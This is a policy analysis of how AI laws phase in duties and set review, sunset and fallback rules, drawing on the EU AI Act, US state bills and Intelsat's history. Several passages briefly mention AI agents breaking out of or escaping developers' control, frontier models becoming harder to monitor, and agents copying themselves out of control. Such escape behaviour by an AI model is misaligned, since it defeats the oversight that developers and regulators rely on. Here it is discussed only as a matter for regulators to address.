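Phasing in means bringing duties or powers into force in stages, on dates or conditions that legislators fix in advance. It lets officials and companies learn from early cases before later stages begin, but it adds no staff and leaves some companies unsupervised for longer. Results under the EU's AI Act have been mixed. Its duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began on schedule, but its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were delayed by 12 to 16 months because standards bodies and national governments were late.

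### Four ways to stage a law

The simplest way to phase in duties and powers is by date. Everyone knows when a duty starts, so companies can plan and regulators can recruit. But legislators choose the date years ahead, when they can only guess how long the preparation will take.

A legislature can also phase in a law by type of duty, for example by requiring incident reports in the first year and independent audits in the third. Officials then practise on the easier duty, which helps only if they learn something they can use on the harder one. Reading incident reports prepares them well for judging an audit, but does little to prepare them for taking a model off the market.

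Phasing in duties by company size usually starts with the largest companies. They have lawyers and compliance staff, so they are likely to produce better early files, which smaller companies can then copy. In AI, however, a company's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are, because a small company can sometimes build a leading model cheaply.

The last option is to start a power only when the regulator has proved that it can use it. For example, a law might let an AI office suspend models once it has hired 40 evaluators and rehearsed three suspensions. This is the most direct answer to early-period risk, but it makes the power easy for the law's opponents to block, since a government that dislikes the office can refuse to pay for the required evaluators. A latest possible start date prevents this, but means that the power will sometimes start before the regulator is ready.

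A regulator's powers can start later than the duties it enforces. The AI Act gave GPAI developers a one-year grace period in which their duties applied but the European Commission could not yet fine them.

### A queue of 200 files

Suppose an office clears 10 files a month and 200 arrive on the first day. The last company waits 20 months for a decision. If the legislature instead divides the companies into four groups of 50 and starts the groups five months apart, nobody waits more than five months. But the last group has no duty to submit anything for the first 15 months.

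In general, if $N$ files go to an office that clears $c$ a month, and the legislature divides them into $k$ equal groups, the longest wait is

$$\frac{N}{kc}$$

and the last group is unsupervised for

$$\frac{(k-1)N}{kc}$$

These always add up to $N/c$, which is 20 months in this example:

| Number of groups | Longest wait for a decision | Time before the last group's duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 0 months |
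| 2 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 2 months | 18 months |

How much phasing helps therefore depends on what companies may do while they wait. If they need approval before they can sell a product, the last company in a single queue loses 20 months of sales. If companies are phased in as four groups, the last one loses only five months of sales but sells an unchecked product for the other 15. If companies may sell while they wait, phasing achieves less. The last product goes unchecked for 20 months under either plan, and under phasing its maker has no legal duty for most of that time.

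Phasing also can't fix a permanent shortage. If 12 new files arrive every month and the office clears 10, the backlog grows by two a month under any timetable.

The main benefit is that later applicants can learn from earlier decisions. In a single queue, all 200 companies write their files before anyone has seen a decision. If 40% leave out something important and need a second review, the office has 80 extra reviews. With four groups, the first 50 companies cause 20 extra reviews. If the office then publishes examples of good files and the error rate drops to 10%, the other 150 companies cause only 15. The total is 35 instead of 80, which saves four and a half months of work.

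A hidden design flaw would also affect 50 companies instead of 200 if someone repaired it before the second group started. Five months is long enough to rewrite a form or guidance but probably too short to amend a statute, since even the quick correction to Britain's fertility law took about eight months from the regulator's first warning.

### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act phases in its duties mainly by date and type. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal briefing published in November, sets out the dates as they stood after the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

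| Duty | Applies from | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Kept |
| Documentation, copyright and other duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Kept, with fines possible a year later |
| Chatbots must identify themselves, deepfakes need labels | 2 August 2026 | Kept, but older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
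| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Added by the Omnibus |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

### What happened in the grace period

Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI developers in the EU, recalls that supervision was very cooperative in the year before August 2026. The Commission expected developers to use that year to check whether the rules covered them, draft their documents, appoint a representative and either sign the voluntary GPAI code of practice or comply in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests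 Regulators*.

Results were patchy even for one of the simpler duties, publishing a summary of the data used to train a model. In early 2026, leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, although some open-source providers had published detailed ones, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In August, more than 30 companies still had no detailed summary. The duty may not yet have applied to all their models, so this count is not a clean measure of non-compliance, and there is no comparison group that faced fines from the start. But a year's notice was not enough to get every company to publish a detailed summary.

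Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to partly make up for its missing powers during the year by relying on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the gap ended, describes the panel as having "recently held its first meeting". The panel is unlikely to have raised many alerts before it met, so the Commission probably lacked this substitute for most of the year.

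### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first formal information requests to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission gave the same figure on 1 September and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

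One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq reports that these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Not every leading developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Relying on this dialogue saves work and rewards companies that talk early. It could also become a bad habit, because informal conversations leave less of a record for outsiders or later officials to check.

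The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model. It can then demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The harder case came in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily submitted documents to the office about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. Officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. They asked how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, they also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

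Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026)). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined anyone.

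The office had therefore used its mildest formal power many times in four months, and apparently none of its stronger ones on a GPAI developer. Starting with the mildest power suits a new regulator. But the grace period had done little to settle whether the Act covers tests before a model's release, a question that became urgent only when officials had an incident to investigate. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials could get around the research exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court may eventually have to decide whether that works.

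### How many people enforce the Act?

Published figures for the AI Office range from 34 to 145 people, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Number | Who it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission official, in Soares | 145 | Whole office |
| Same official | 34 | Regulation and compliance team |
| Same official | 38 | AI safety team |
| Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, in Soares | About 35 | People working on enforcement |
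| Agence Europe | 40 of 140 | People working on AI safety, and whole office |
| Stan | 36 | Evaluation unit |
| The New Indian Express | About 125 | Whole office |

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe) and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) give figures for safety staff that are close to the official's 38. The totals are harder to reconcile. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) gave a total 20 lower than the official's figure from July. People may have left, or temporary staff may have been counted differently.

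Reports of the expansion also differ. AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If Soares is right, the enforcement powers began at least five months before the staff the Commission wanted for them could start work.

If 35 enforcement staff were spread evenly over 30 companies, each company would get about one. Touzet would concentrate them on the few developers of the most capable models. With five such developers, each would have a team of seven, which is enough to read a long safety report properly. The drawback is that nobody would check the other 25 companies.

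Even with enough money and staff, the AI Office can be unready if another government controls access to the models it has to test. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after the US export order, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

### Enforce early or talk first?

Before the powers began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking for confident early enforcement. They argued that the regime's credibility depends on officials using penalties where appropriate. Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She also warned officials against waiting for a visible disaster before looking at biological risks or loss of control.

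A Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers instead. There are good reasons for this too. The office is small, parts of the law are unclear, and an early defeat in court would show every developer the law's limits. Early fines would also bring political backlash. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

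Touzet's claim is a plausible prediction, because officials copy precedents and companies plan around them, but there is little research on whether agencies' early habits last. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, puts more weight on resources. He told AFP that the office needs technical staff, political backing and operational independence to enforce decisively.

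The disagreement would be smaller if both sides separated clear duties from doubtful ones. A missing training-data summary is easy to prove, so the office could take such a case to a final decision while still talking to developers about the research exemption. Officials would practise drafting charges, hearing a company's defence and setting a fine, with little risk of losing. But training-data summaries mainly protect copyright holders. A year of well-run copyright cases could make the office look active while the most dangerous models received little attention, so the office would need to keep most of its safety staff off those cases.

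### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses six days before the first of them were due to apply. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus's recitals attribute the delay to technical standards and some national authorities not being ready on time. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before the details of the requirements were finished and, in some countries, before the supervising authority was ready.

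In that situation, a delay was probably better than going ahead. The EU's medical device rules show what happens when deadlines arrive before there are enough certifiers. But the timing of the delay hurt companies that had prepared. Finland had warned about this months earlier in its comments to the Council of the EU (2026), arguing that complications such as new bans would make the law less predictable and push its adoption closer to August.

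Legislators chose new fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are published. Legal 500 therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. A condition such as "twelve months after the standards appear" would have matched the duty to people's readiness, but the standards bodies would have controlled when the law began. Companies that disliked the law would also have gained from delays to the standards.

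The delay has a lasting effect because the rules generally cover an older system only if its maker significantly changes the design after the start date. For example, if a company launches a recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the tool stays outside the rules, but the same tool launched in January 2028 would be covered. Each month of delay therefore leaves more systems permanently exempt and gives companies a reason to launch early.

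Some officials are using the extra time for the learning that phasing is meant to allow. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. The AI Office has drafted a template for the assessment, and Uuk reports that the office invited organisations to try it a year before the duty applies. A hospital or bank that finds an unanswerable question in the draft can report it without breaking any law.

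National authorities may still delay enforcement. The Commission said in August 2026 that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating them properly and giving them enough resources. Even with one start date for all 27 countries, supervision will be unequal if some authorities are fully staffed and others have been named but have no staff. Companies supervised by authorities that aren't ready get an unofficial grace period.

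The same package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images without consent, with effect from 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The ban started on time, about four months after the package entered into force, but the guidelines on how to apply it were still a draft, with comments open until 8 January (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Legislators had accepted missing guidance in this part of the Act, while treating missing standards as a reason to delay another. The difference is defensible because most companies can tell what a "nudification" app is without guidelines, whereas a standard for testing recruitment software takes technical work to develop.

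### American states

US state laws mostly start different types of duties at different times. Illinois's SB 315 is the clearest example, with general duties starting in 2027 and annual independent audits in 2028. Auditors will be able to read a year's worth of companies' safety frameworks before they have to assess one. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable second stage for audits, but its penalties do escalate, with fines available from January 2027 and higher fines for repeat violations.

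The states have also produced a staged system without planning to. A large developer has had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, and will face New York's much shorter deadline from January 2027. It can build a reporting system to meet California's deadline, then speed it up for New York's. New York's officials could also learn what a useful report looks like from a year of Californian reports, if California shares them. But each state drafts its own definitions, so a developer that has learned California's may have to relearn part of the job for New York.

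Under the 2025 versions of two California bills, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state (AB 1405), and the state could approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices (SB 813). Measures like these could support phasing by readiness. For example, a state could start compulsory audits once ten qualified auditors had enrolled. It would need to measure the auditors' capacity as well as their number, since most of Europe's medical device certifiers turned out to be small.

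### Staged risk assessment

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how light duties for frontier developers could grow into heavy ones. He starts from four things governments were already asking companies to do, and extends each of them:

| Subject | First duty | Later duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Notify the government in advance | Submit a risk assessment, then obtain approval |
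| Security | Describe protections against theft and tampering | Meet stricter written standards |
| Data centres | Report large centres and large foreign computing jobs | Give auditors usage reports, then accept inspections |
| Release | Share the company's own safety tests | Allow independent tests, then obtain permission to release |

In the first row, a developer would begin by telling officials that it planned a large training run. Later it would also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already prepare such cases. An independent assessor would review the developer's case. In the last stage, the developer could not start training until the regulator was satisfied, as with rocket launches and some biological experiments.

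This order suits a new regulator because each stage gives officials information they need for the next. Officials who have received 20 notifications know when companies make their plans and how much companies can predict about a model before training it. The officials can then ask for a realistic safety case. If they required approval from the start, they would be judging safety cases before anyone had written a good one.

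Belfield's stages have no dates. Each duty tightens "as AI systems become more capable and associated risks rise", whether or not officials are ready. This avoids heavy rules for harmless systems. But if models improve suddenly, the regulator may have to move from notification to approval within months, before it has learned much from the first stage. Belfield does not specify how capable a model must be for each step, so developers and officials could argue about when a step is due.

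His scheme also relies on computing power as a rough measure of risk, because officials can know how large a training run will be before it starts but often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. He accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers could build frontier models with far less computing power or spread the training over many sites.

At the international level, Belfield points to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive over the following decades. This is encouraging evidence that an oversight body can start with a narrow job and grow, but that pace may be too slow for AI. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes phasing over six years, partly because regulators lack technical capacity. Even that looks slow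 compared with the technology. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will double 18 times in six years.

### Slipping deadlines and lobbying

Every delay gives companies time to argue for another one. A company also has less reason to prepare if it expects the deadline to move. Let $r$ be the chance of a postponement, $W$ the money a company wastes by preparing for a deadline that moves, and $F$ the cost of being unprepared for one that holds. Preparing is the cheaper choice if

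$$r < \frac{F}{F+W}$$

Suppose a company that prepares early would waste £1 million if the deadline were postponed, because it would have to redo the work. If it didn't prepare and the deadline held, it would lose £3 million in fines and rushed repairs. The company should prepare unless it thinks a postponement is more than 75% likely. If missing the deadline would cost only £1 million, it should stop preparing once a postponement looks more likely than not. One postponement makes a second seem more likely, and if enough companies stop preparing, their unreadiness becomes an argument for postponing again.

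The AI Act only partly supports this worry. Its high-risk rules were postponed, but the dates for its GPAI rules didn't change in 2025 or 2026, despite pressure from Washington. One likely reason is that the GPAI rules depended mostly on the Commission and a few developers, while the high-risk rules needed standards bodies and 27 governments to finish their work. The official reasons for the postponement don't mention lobbying, but official reasons rarely do, so the omission is weak evidence of how much influence companies had.

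Time can also help people who want stricter rules. The ban on non-consensual sexual images came in the same package as the postponement. The break-ins by AI agents became public in the last weeks of the GPAI grace period, and Uuk reports that campaigners later cited loss-of-control incidents when they urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. A company that lobbies for an extra year therefore risks a tougher law if a serious incident happens in that year.

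The case for phasing is strongest where thousands of companies would otherwise submit files at once, as with high-risk AI. It is much weaker for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to create a long queue of first reports and their unsupervised months are the most dangerous. A legislature could make frontier developers' duty to provide information enforceable from the first day and phase in only the duties that need new standards, auditors or approvals.

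## Which review, expiry and fallback rules are proposed?

Phasing in a power sets when it starts, but doesn't address what happens if legislators drafted it badly or officials never use it. Review, sunset and fallback rules cover those cases. A review clause requires someone to evaluate a rule or body at a set time or after a set event. A sunset clause ends the rule or body unless someone renews it. A fallback rule moves a decision elsewhere when the responsible body fails to make it. For a new AI regulator, a review soon after the first use of each strong power is probably the most useful of these, and an expiry date for the whole regulator is the most dangerous.

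### Reviews on fixed dates

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the review schedule in the EU's AI Act, as it stood in April 2026 before the Omnibus amendments. Every year, the Commission must check whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether the Act's system of supervision needs amending. By August 2029, it must publish a report on the whole Act that considers whether the EU needs a separate agency. It must also assess the Act's enforcement by August 2031.

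The reports on supervision must cover national authorities' funding and staff, and the fines they have imposed. They should therefore show whether any governments have named an authority without giving it staff.

If nobody acts on a report, the law stays as it is. The Commission doesn't have to propose amendments unless it thinks they are necessary, and Parliament and the Council then have to agree to them. The Commission also evaluates its own AI Office. It must take other bodies' findings into account, but it has little incentive to find that its staff misused a power and some incentive to find that they need a bigger budget.

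If the Omnibus did not change these dates, the first report will also come too early for part of the law. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, the same day the report on supervision is due.

California's review is narrower and more frequent. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions in SB 53. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the current definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which can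 ignore them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for the duty.

The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it. These criteria closely follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who cite an earlier New York AI law. Under that law, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few reported anything. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Training compute, for example, becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers spend more computing power on running models after training.

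SB 53's yearly review covers who must comply but not what they must report. For example, the department does not have to examine the threshold for reporting incidents, even though Californian officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below it. Whistleblowers might fill part of this gap, because from 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymised yearly summary of their reports, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

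### Reviews after the first use

Suppose a law requires a review every $R$ months, and the first use of a power is equally likely to fall at any point between two reviews. The average wait from first use to the next review is then

$$\frac{R}{2}$$

The average wait for a review is six months when reviews are yearly and two years when they happen every four years. A clause that requires a review within 90 days of the first use cuts the wait to three months at most.

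A review on a fixed date can also come before there is anything to examine. If a regulator has a 20% chance each year of suspending a model for the first time, there is a 64% chance that it will have suspended none after two years. The reviewers would then have no cases to study. They might report that the power had caused no problems, which would be true but uninformative because the power had not been used.

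In January 2027, the European Commission may open its first formal proceedings over the AI agents' break-ins. The evaluation of the AI Office is due 19 months later. A 90-day clause would require a review of the procedure by April 2027, while the officials involved still remembered what had confused them. The case would probably still be open, so this review should stick to practical matters, such as whether the deadlines were realistic and whether the office could get the evidence it needed. A second review could follow the final decision.

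The same clause would have required a review of the US order against Anthropic by 10 September 2026. By then the government had restored both models, and no law required it to explain how it would handle the next case.

First use is the better review trigger for finding latent design flaws, but it has three weaknesses. One use seldom reveals a rare flaw. A power that officials never use never triggers a review, even if they should have used it. Officials can also avoid the trigger by calling an order something else. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so a clause that covered only orders would have missed that request. A well-drafted clause would count any request that has the effect of an order, and would also set a fixed review date, such as two years after the power begins, in case officials never use it.

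Some AI proposals combine scheduled reviews with revisions triggered by events. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that developers send a government clearing house reports of dangerous findings about the models they use internally. The reporting form would be reviewed at least once a year, with an emergency revision when a new kind of risk appears, such as evidence that AI agents can copy themselves out of a developer's control. He takes the idea from international bank rules, which regulators have revised several times.

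Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to review their AI controls every three or six months and to include near misses in those reviews. For a regulator, a near miss might be an order that one official drafted and another stopped. Such a case can expose the same flaw as a bad order without harming anyone. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested his framework in practice.

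### Rules that expire

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) defines temporary laws as statutes with a clause that ends their legal authority on a set date. The US Congress often passes such laws, and they have a long history there and elsewhere. One of Gersen's examples is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Temporary laws can lead companies to reveal information about their industry, because those that want a law extended have to show why they still need it.

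Supporters of sunset clauses also argue that legislators who have to return to a subject will know more about it and can change course. This argument is attractive for AI because nobody can write a good permanent definition today. But Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also rejects the claim that they restrain spending by making Congress face the full cost each time, because budget rules have many exceptions and temporary laws can create costs after they end.

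Her doubts about information seem especially relevant to frontier AI. If a law expires after three years and the regulator has suspended one model in that time, legislators will have one case to judge the law by, and they could have studied that case without an expiry date.

Another claim is that doubters will accept a law more easily if it is temporary. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this with 1,639 American adults, who read about laws with no expiry date, an ordinary sunset clause, or a sunset clause that depended on an evaluation. The paper's title suggests that the results did not support the claim. The evaluation-based clause is the more interesting one for AI because it gives the legislature a finding to vote on as well as a deadline. But whoever writes the evaluation then has great influence over whether the law survives.

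A temporary rule might also have benefits after it ends. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) suggests that governments could use temporary law as a kind of "nudge". If developers had to report incidents for three years, some might continue afterwards out of habit or because customers had come to expect it. Officials' shared norms might also persist, although a norm about using a power is of little use once the power has expired.

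The main objection to expiry is that it gives opponents a veto. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators want to keep an AI regulator and 45 want no regulation at all. If renewal needs 60 votes, the regulator closes despite its majority support, whereas it would survive if closing it required a majority vote.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* adds that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it. If the regulator's expiry would bring back an older ban on releasing any unapproved model, many of the 45 opponents would vote to renew the regulator, but supporters of a ban could then block renewal. Drafters therefore have to choose what follows expiry as carefully as they choose the date.

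EU legislators chose a milder default for the Commission's powers to amend parts of the AI Act without new legislation, including the list of high-risk uses. Most of these powers last five years from August 2024. According to the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU, they then renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the powers nine months before they run out, and Parliament or the Council can revoke them at any time.

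American states have long used expiry dates to control agencies. A study for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, concludes that state legislatures use sunset reviews mainly as a bargaining tool. Many legislators work part-time and know less than the executive, so the threat of closure helps them influence an agency's plans. The same threat could help a legislature correct a badly behaved AI regulator, but it could also help a powerful developer. A committee chair might tell the regulator that renewal would go more smoothly if it dropped an investigation of that developer. By 2009, five states had repealed their sunset laws, according to a list that the Mercatus Center reproduces.

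### Intelsat's interim agreements

A temporary arrangement can end without leaving a gap if a permanent one replaces it. Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and managed a network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements in 1964 and moved to permanent ones in 1973. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) present Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

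The United States wanted a quick success in the space race. It started talks after passing a law in August 1962, and by August 1964 it had an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system. In return, the US promised to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk.

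Under the promise, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 (the clause is cited in a 1967 American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*). The committee reported in December 1968, and a conference opened two months later. It took three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia to agree a text in May 1971. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, by which time Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to more than 80 (SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*). The agreement capped the American share of votes at 40% and took management away from Comsat.

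The US gave up control even though its negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. The fixed reporting date and the duty to hold a conference probably helped bring this about by making delay visible. The permanent agreement's stated purpose was to "continue and carry forward" the existing system, so users kept their satellite service while diplomats negotiated (*Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*).

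But early decisions outlasted the interim rules. The US used its early influence to get the type of satellite it preferred, one that stays above a fixed point on the Earth and needs only simple ground stations. The network covered every continent by 1969, four years before the other members gained a larger share of the votes. An interim AI body could make equally lasting choices, such as allowing a developer to publish a model's weights.

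The comparison with an AI regulator is weak in other ways. Intelsat provided a service its members wanted, so it never had to give orders to an unwilling company. MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that AGI would have greater military importance than communications satellites, that governments have been less involved in developing it, and that the US depends more on its allies for it. They think the model holds despite these differences. Perhaps the most serious problem, which they mention only briefly, is that a country with a growing lead has less reason to promise a renegotiation. American negotiators accepted one for Intelsat because they expected their lead to shrink.

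Speed is also a problem, because Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, long enough for many generations of AI models. A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and is meant to avoid locking in major decisions. It would also give the project a monopoly on developing AGI. These aims conflict to some extent, since there would be no rival to take over if the project's members decided the monopoly was a mistake.

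### When the responsible body does nothing

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that good AI laws should work even if the people who wrote them lose power, just as engineers design aircraft that can still land after an engine fails. American AI policy has relied heavily on the executive branch. President Biden's order on AI, for example, lasted only until President Trump's first week in office.

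Its first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress that would protect employees who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to serious dangers. An employee who suffers retaliation would first go to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court, so the department's inaction could delay a case but not end it.

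The employee has to start this fallback, so no official can block the move to court, but a worker who has just lost a job may not want to pay for a lawsuit. Another weakness, acknowledged in the essay, is that a hostile department could issue a rushed decision before the 180 days are up, though it would still have to put its reasons on record.

The second example is technical expertise outside the executive. Congress could revive its old advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, or create something similar. A more ambitious version would fund a network of experts to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. This expertise would support fallback rules, which work only if the body that takes over a decision is competent. For example, a judge who receives a dispute about a model's biological risks after 180 days needs someone who can explain the tests. The proposal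 isn't strictly a fallback rule itself, because no decision moves from one body to another.

The essay proposes basing the state network at the Federal Trade Commission, with legal guarantees of neutral access. That seems risky now that the commission is no longer independent of the president. An administration that wanted to weaken AI enforcement could also hinder the network meant to make up for weak enforcement. According to the essay, legislation to create such a network is unlikely to pass without a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

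Its author concedes that spreading authority can slow down a later government with good policies, and that some states will experiment badly, but still prefers decentralised power while AI is new, because nobody can know yet which limits will be right. That preference is reasonable for routine enforcement, but a fallback that takes 180 days is no use in an emergency. The US government restricted Anthropic's models within hours of its first phone call. A fallback for such decisions would need a time limit of perhaps 48 hours, after which a named minister or judge would have to decide.

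Intelsat used a different fallback for disagreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it forever.

The EU's Omnibus includes a weaker version. A national authority that suspects a breach by an AI system that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it does not. The rule doesn't let the national authority take over the case.

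| Device | Who has to act | When | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation of the AI Office | European Commission | By 2 August 2028 | The office keeps its existing powers |
| SB 53's definitions | California's Department of Technology, then the legislature | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | The definitions stay the same |
| Ordinary sunset clause | Legislature | Before the expiry date | The rule or body ends |
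| EU powers to amend the AI Act | Parliament or the Council, if it objects | At least three months before each five-year period ends | The powers continue |
| Intelsat's voting rule | Members | Within 60 days | Some decisions need fewer votes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Department of Labor | Within 180 days | The employee can go to court |

### A licensing office that misses its deadlines

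An invented example shows how the devices work together. A new office has to approve AI models before release and has three months to decide on each one. On its first day it receives 12 applications, and three more arrive every month, but it can decide only two a month. After $t$ months, the number waiting is

$$12 + 3t - 2t = 12 + t$$

At the end of the third month, the office has decided six of the original 12 applications, and the other six are overdue.

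If the law requires a review after two years, 36 applications will be waiting when the review is finished. Suppose the government then hires more evaluators, which takes four months and doubles the office's capacity to four decisions a month. The queue will have grown to 40 by then and will start to shrink by one a month. It will clear in month 68, more than five and a half years after the office opened.

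Now suppose the first missed deadlines trigger a review, which reports in month 5. The new evaluators start in month 9, when 21 applications are waiting, and the queue is gone by month 30. The problem and the remedy are the same, but the queue ends more than three years sooner because the review came earlier.

If the expiry date is set at three years, an early review means that legislators vote on an office that has cleared its queue. With the later review, about 32 applications are still waiting when they vote, and opponents of licensing will say that the office has failed. Developers who dislike licensing could lengthen the queue by submitting huge files just before the vote. The law must also specify what happens to waiting applications if the office closes. If the duty to hold a licence ends too, the developers can release their models unchecked, but if the duty remains, no developer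 can get a licence.

One fallback rule approves an application automatically after three months, but this rewards a developer for making a dangerous model hard to assess. Another refuses it automatically, which lets officials block a model without giving a reason. Moving late applications to a second body avoids both problems if the model stays off the market in the meantime. In this example, the second body would receive six applications at the end of the third month and one a month after that. It would clear its queue in six months if it could decide two a month, but if it could decide only one, six applications would always be waiting. A fallback body therefore needs its own staff before the first deadline passes.

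The office might also rush its decisions to avoid losing cases. Reviewers should therefore look at how many decisions change on appeal, as well as how many are late.

### What frequent reviews and divided authority cost

Reviews take up the time of the people whose work they examine. If a licensing office has six evaluators and each review occupies two of them for a month, quarterly reviews use 11% of the evaluators' working time for the year, while a yearly review uses about 3%. An office that already misses its deadlines has little time for four reviews a year, unless outsiders do most of the reviewing.

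Companies may also hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could change in a few months. For example, the definition of a frontier model could change halfway through a developer's training run. Legislators can reduce this problem by separating reviews from changes. A regulator could examine every first use immediately but change its rules only once a year, with six months' notice. Dangerous flaws, such as the ban that stopped British fertility doctors from sharing vital information, should be fixed sooner.

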